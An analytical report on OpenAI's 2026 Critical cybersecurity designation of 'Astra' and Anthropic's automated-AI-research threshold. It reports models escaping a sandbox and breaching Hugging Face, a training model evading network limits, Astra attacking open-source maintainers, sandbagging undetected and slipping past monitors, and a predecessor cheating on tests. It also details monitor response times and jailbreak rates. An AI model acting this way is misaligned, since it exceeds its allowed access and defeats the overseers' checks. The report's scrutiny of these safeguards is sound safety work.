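2. It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

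An exploit uses a flaw in software to make a system do something its owner has not allowed, such as running an intruder's commands. A **zero-day exploit** uses a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. A **hardened target** is a system with enough added protection that an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take it over.

A model meets the first condition if, working alone, it can develop new ways into many of the world's best-protected systems. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out an original attack when told, for example, to disrupt a bank. A model might meet only one of these conditions, since making a tool for a break-in and running a whole operation are different skills.

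The threshold for High is lower. A model reaches it by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI puts no numbers on "many" or "hardened", so people can disagree about where High ends and Critical begins.

### From High to Critical in seven months

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the previous step |
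|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time | – |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra | 183 |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | 2 |

The February date comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company reached its August conclusion the night before the announcement, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

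The alarm came 183 days after the first High model, which is almost exactly the six months that safeguards take to build in the earlier example. A developer that started building the safeguards for Critical as soon as it had a High model might therefore have been ready, but only just.

OpenAI spent the next 25 days gathering evidence about a model it already had, so Astra may have been Critical by 7 August.

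### The evidence for the designation

Most of the tests bear on the first condition.

| Test | What Astra had to do | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws | First, indirectly |
| OpenAI's replacement set | Build exploits for 20 recently disclosed flaws | First, indirectly |
| OpenAI's expert assessments | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | First, directly |
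| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | First, directly |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks | Second |

ExploitBench tests models on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, a short description of each flaw and the official fix. Graders award partial credit for 16 signs of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

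A perfect score on known flaws can't show that a model finds unknown ones. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about these flaws in training (contamination). In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled another published flaw and exploited that one instead.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced far less text. It also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That discovery is better evidence about the first condition than the score is. But all 20 flaws came from one browser engine, and the condition requires many systems.

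The perfect score also makes Astra look closer to the limit of this skill than it is. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 869 known flaws, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress or for getting in through a different flaw.

The expert assessments come closest to the wording of the first condition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The specialists supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

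Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the names of the products.

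Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-day flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which supports the claim about many systems. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve such challenges, since a model that could solve a third of them would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

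OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat hardened targets, but Irregular did not see it defeat any fully hardened ones. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time and help. The results would have been easier to compare if the framework had defined the term.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show that Astra can carry out long operations, but not that its strategies were new or that the targets were hardened. OpenAI's plain-language summary of its finding also covers only the first condition.

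Meeting one condition is enough for the Critical designation, so applying it to Astra was reasonable. The evidence is strong that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, but less complete on how many hardened systems it can defeat. Given these results, treating the model as Critical was much safer than debating whether it can defeat "many" such systems.

### Why OpenAI slowed down in August

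Two separate events led OpenAI to hold back work that summer.

In July, other OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It was also not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach was therefore partly a failure to assess the model's capabilities correctly.

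The Astra finding came in August and concerned a model that had not taken part in the breach.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
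| Astra work that did not meet the stricter security controls | Astra finding | As each job met the controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Higher safety and security requirements for training future versions of Astra | 28 August |

OpenAI's explanations did not always separate the causes so clearly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both events as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September it said more specifically that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training systems. That pause included some of Astra's training.

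The delay that followed the Astra finding had no fixed length. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that, according to OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese, people could not proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met. Many Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

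### What had changed when the largest run resumed

By 28 August OpenAI had put new requirements in place for the large run. The controls it had described ten days earlier included stronger isolation for any code a model writes. The company had also designed its network so that one compromised job or service would not by itself give a model access to the internet.

Detectors now also examined a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit in which it produces text, and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work.

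A model could therefore act for about an hour before anyone stopped it. That is much less than the 12 hours or more that Astra needed to defeat a hardened target, but it could be plenty of time for a model that already has a working exploit. OpenAI also had reason to doubt its inner defences. In an internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in the company's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on such software alone, because further layers of defence contain it.

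OpenAI resumed the run because it had new safeguards, not because it had found Astra less capable. Four days later it concluded that Astra was Critical. Requiring new safeguards was the right kind of condition for a restart after a breach, but the safeguards were incomplete. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training got past the network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped again.

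### Whether the framework required a full halt

OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) linked the August slowdown to the framework's requirements. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, because jobs that met the new controls could continue.

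This was compatible with the rule for two reasons. First, on 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it had not concluded that it was. Second, the rule requires OpenAI to have *specified* the safeguards, which is easier than having them tested and working.

A stricter rule would have required a halt as soon as OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The larger weakness is that the framework described no standard for safeguards at that level. OpenAI had to decide which safeguards would be good enough when it already had a valuable model waiting for release.

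### OpenAI's case that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided that Astra was safe enough to release. Both relied on an internal safeguards report, and OpenAI published a summary of it. The safety argument covers the danger that people might misuse Astra for attacks and the danger that Astra might take harmful actions nobody asked for.

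OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with ten independent attempts, each with the remaining 8.5% chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also uses other safeguards. Classifiers check the model's output, accounts that look risky get a stricter version, and OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

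Four outside companies tried to defeat the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. These results are encouraging, though attackers outside the company's programme had little time to try in the 27 days after the first alarm.

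The argument that Astra won't take unrequested actions is less convincing. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

But Astra may recognise such tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In a later comparison on about 50,000 coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for Sol. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

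Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found scope violations and gaps in monitoring. Astra attempted attacks on the maintainers of open-source software during testing, so its clean record in OpenAI's cheating tests does not hold in every setting.

OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch what alignment training misses, and it acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its less capable predecessor. When testers told it to, Astra could underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

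OpenAI also says that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This is relevant to customers, who use models with those safeguards on, but it is less reassuring about capability tests, in which developers switch safeguards off to see what a model can do. During those tests, the sandbox and monitors have to be enough to prevent a breach.

### What critics said

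Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or restricted some releases and that OpenAI had paused some work, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asked whether the companies would slow down or let their financial ambitions override their concerns.

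The record supports part of this scepticism. OpenAI gave up some weeks of work, in what Fortune called its first pause in AI development over safety, but Astra was on its way to customers within a month of the alarm. However, OpenAI published an inconvenient finding before the company was certain of it, and the safeguards made the product worse for some paying users. OpenAI accepted that the limits would also stop some legitimate security work, such as writing test exploits to see which flaws need fixing first. Astra completed 2.4% of these exploit-writing tasks under standard access and 92% under the programme for approved defenders.

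### How early the warning came

OpenAI did the first part of the task well. It published its first framework in December 2023, more than two and a half years before the alarm. The definition it applied to Astra dated from April 2025, so the company can't be accused of writing it to suit the model.

OpenAI raised the alarm only after the model that might have crossed the threshold existed, so the safety buffer was close to zero. Any Astra work before 7 August took place without the controls that OpenAI later considered necessary, and another OpenAI model had escaped from a test only weeks before.

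OpenAI's 2023 framework gave its Preparedness team the job of forecasting risks so that the company could plan for them. OpenAI did something like this for the High level: in December 2025 it was already planning as though new models could be High, Bloomberg Government reported, about two months before it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It gave no similar public notice for Critical, though it may have had an internal forecast.

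When OpenAI announced the Astra finding, it compared its approach with its June 2025 biology warning. It gave the public about as much notice in both cases, 25 days before the designation for Astra and 29 for biology. But in 2025 OpenAI had started on the safeguards well before the notice, while in 2026 it was still building some of the most important ones after the alarm, such as monitoring for all of Astra's work with tools.

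OpenAI's current work on the Critical level in biology is a better example to follow. It has four tests for that level, each with a preliminary indicative threshold, and Astra was below all of them. In one test, which measures how well a model predicts the effects of protein changes on function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI also brought together 25 experts to discuss which obstacles to watch and which safeguards a Critical model would need. The same system card describes no comparable thresholds for the cybersecurity tests. If OpenAI had set a few such thresholds and had harder tests ready when GPT-5.6 Sol was new, it might have anticipated the Critical level one model earlier.

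### The unfinished rewrite of the framework

On 18 August OpenAI promised to change its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November. It said on 28 September that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training. In November it published its account of how it manages risk at each stage, but did not announce a new Preparedness Framework with it. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate document, in which OpenAI explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

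The published rule for a Critical model is therefore still the one from April 2025. OpenAI has since developed further requirements in practice, including isolation, encryption of the weights, monitoring of all tool use, and an alignment test before internal use. Until OpenAI writes these into the framework, outsiders can't tell which of them it could drop for the next Critical model.

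## Worked case: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical after testing that model's capabilities, whereas Anthropic's decision concerned the overall pace of its research and depended on models it expected to have later.

### Two ways to reach the threshold

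If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner, leaving developers less time to prepare. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI research as well as research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which probably suits current systems best.

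Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- **Replacement:** its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration:** the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling.

To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Speedups from hiring more people or buying more computers don't count as automation. The trend must also seem likely to speed up further if it continues.

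Testers can check whether a single model could replace researchers. But acceleration is a property of the company as a whole, so Anthropic has to measure how fast its models are improving and then work out why.

### Why doubling the rate turns 9× into 81×

In the policy's example, a developer triples its training compute in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

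Because progress multiplies, its rate has to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

rate relative to baseline = log(actual yearly growth) / log(baseline yearly growth)

Eighteenfold growth is only about 1.3 times the baseline rate of ninefold growth (log 18 / log 9). If the baseline were the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated in 2024, doubling the rate would require more than 1,200-fold yearly growth.

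Doubling researchers' output would usually do much less. Suppose it doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to ninefold. Computation still triples, because more productive researchers don't automatically get more chips. Effective compute grows 27-fold a year, which is 1.5 times the baseline rate. To reach 81-fold growth, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold a year, or three times as fast as before.

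Doubling research output may not double algorithmic progress, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments have to share the same computers. If algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of research output, researchers would need to be nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

### How the definition changed

| Date | Definition or change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
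| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI fully automates entry-level research, or dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Overall capabilities must improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

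On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that the entry-level threshold, then called AI R&D-4, was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it adopted a rewritten policy that dropped the threshold. The main safeguard remained, because Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But the new policy no longer had an intermediate level that could have served as a warning that automation was approaching.

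Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which the company said it had not intended. The 2025 wording supports that account because it already referred to the rate of effective scaling.

In July, Anthropic considered a case in which AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then speed up the next round. It acknowledged that this had been difficult to define.

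The July reasoning is sound for timing safeguards, because the safety buffer depends on how fast capabilities grow, not on who does the research. It is less convincing for human oversight, because a company would meet neither condition if AI did most of its research at an unchanged pace, even though its staff might understand their own models less each month.

Each of the three changes in 2026 removed a lower threshold or ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic might have reached the threshold sooner, and Anthropic made them as its models were getting closer to it. Anthropic had a reason for each change, but the earlier objection that it is judging itself applies here too. It could have answered much of that objection by also publishing its results under the earlier definitions. Even under the revised wording, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the last change.

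### How Anthropic ruled the threshold out

Anthropic's system cards used three main kinds of evidence, and all of them became less useful as the models improved.

**Research tasks** show whether a model can do parts of a researcher's job, but the best of these tests had saturated by August 2026. Earlier, *wunan's shortform* quoted a critic who found all the AI research tests in one system card close to saturation, and very little evidence in it against imminent dramatic acceleration. Even an unsaturated test would reveal little about the company's pace, because most tests have a set goal, while researchers also have to decide what is worth trying.

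**Staff surveys** collect employees' estimates of how much faster they work with AI. In the same card, heavy users reported a median speedup of 2× and a mean above 3×. wunan didn't believe these figures, citing METR's finding that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had faulted the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and also criticised that report for overlooking acceleration that could come before full automation.

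By October, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and one person's speedup is not the whole company's. In the square-root example, a twelvefold increase in output would raise the overall rate to about 2.2 times the baseline, so even an increase this large would put the company only just past the threshold.

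Capability indices come closest to measuring what the policy describes. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and measures how steeply it rises from one model to the next. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5× in September, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7×. Neither estimate was far below 2×, and both depended on which models Anthropic counted.

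The evidence against replacement held up better. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction, with human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

### The dispute over the August risk report

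In its August report, which covered its models up to 15 July, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the newsletter writer Zinner (2026) quotes the main finding, that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

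METR published a review of this part of the report on 5 November, after reading the unredacted version. By Zinner's account, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

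Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been just as accurate if the speedup had been 1.2. In the policy's example, 1.97 times the baseline rate means 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The private figures therefore showed that Anthropic was too close to the threshold to confidently rule out having reached it.

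### METR's wider assessment

On the same day, METR published a second, broader report on Anthropic's acceleration. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal benchmark scores, training data, computing use and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate was higher than the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

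| Estimate | Rate relative to baseline | Yearly growth if the baseline is 9× |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | At least 27× |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 42× |
| METR's index estimate | 1.9 | 65× |
| METR's calculation from the August report | 1.97 | 76× |
| Threshold | 2 | 81× |

The estimates come from different methods and periods, so the table does not show a steady rise. The last column uses the policy's illustrative baseline, not a measurement of Anthropic's actual growth.

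After weighing all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

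METR also gave reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in this finding.

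The 80% figure makes it harder to say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2), which is short of a doubling against the first of the policy's two baselines. If progress is three times as fast as before, the same calculation gives 2.1 (3 / 1.4), which would be enough.

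METR's evidence is therefore compatible with either answer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). She was writing nearly four months after 15 July, so her view does not contradict that of the researchers who thought Anthropic was still below the threshold on that date.

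The public cannot settle the question from METR's report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real danger, but the redactions mean outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

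### Three filings and a system card

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to investors. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Anthropic amended it again on 10 November, and its description of the risk changed each time.

| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
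|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | In the Mythos 5.2 system card, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

On 2 November Anthropic still said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reported this. Anthropic removed the sentence eight days later. According to Zinner, who quotes the filings, the company had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

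Gizmodo also reported that the 10 November filing treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5.2 was released the day before.

The card and the filing can both be right. In the card, Anthropic assessed one model, Mythos 5.2, and did not think it was close to replacing the company's researchers. In the filing, Anthropic assessed the company's expected progress. But people who read only the card would have been misled about how near the threshold was. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

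### What a forecast can do

An index is a lagging indicator, because researchers have to make an improvement, train a model with it and test that model before the score changes. They then need scores from several models to see that the trend has steepened. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the trend steepened around October 2025, about 13 months before Anthropic's determination. At twice the old rate, 13 months is enough for 26 months of ordinary progress. The threshold may have been met only late in this period, since METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role at first.

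**Leading indicators** can change earlier. They include the share of research that AI leads, spending on AI agents and the scores of unreleased models. But the first two mostly measure what goes into research, and doubling the inputs doesn't necessarily double progress. A forecast estimates how much progress the inputs will produce. Because the policy says "observe or expect", Anthropic can act on a forecast before the index confirms it.

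Forecasts can also be too low. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. A developer that waits until its forecasters are sure may act too late.

Outsiders can't check the forecast behind Anthropic's decision. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. This secrecy matters less than it would if Anthropic had concluded that the threshold had not been met, because wrongly declaring it met leads mainly to unnecessary safeguards.

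Anthropic may still have had a commercial reason to announce rapid progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, so some investors may have welcomed the news. Anthropic could give METR a dated forecast for each new model before training ends, and METR could later publish how accurate it was. This would show whether the forecasts are reliable without revealing how the models work.

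### What the threshold requires

Anthropic attaches five plans of its own to the threshold:

- Run ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- Assess its models' alignment, partly by studying their internal workings and testing whether its auditing methods can be fooled.
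- Become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together.
- Report on this work in risk reports that at least one independent outside party reviews.

None of these plans slows training, and some began before the determination. Anthropic had started the security projects by April, and by August a monitor was checking every action of about 30,000 AI agents on its most-used internal platform before they could carry it out. That month, the monitor blocked more than 20,000 of the roughly one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. METR had reported in March that one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week test.

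Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole. A developer should make a strong case that neither state-backed teams nor its own most privileged employees could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard on its own.

The policy could require a delay only through the commitments that depend on competitors, which replaced the withdrawn pause pledge. These commitments cover "highly capable" models that Anthropic has or "will imminently develop", so a forecast could trigger them, but only if Anthropic also has the necessary evidence about its competitors. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced later in November was a separate decision.

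The determination also leaves it unclear when Anthropic must seek outside review. A heavily redacted risk report needs outside review if it covers a highly capable model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met without naming such a model. If it applies the definition model by model, the next report might be exempt from mandatory review even though the company believes dramatic acceleration is under way.

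In the 2 November filing, Anthropic said it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. UA.News reports that the company was considering a policy change to keep humans in control of that work. None of Anthropic's five plans for this threshold limits how it trains its models, but such a rule could.
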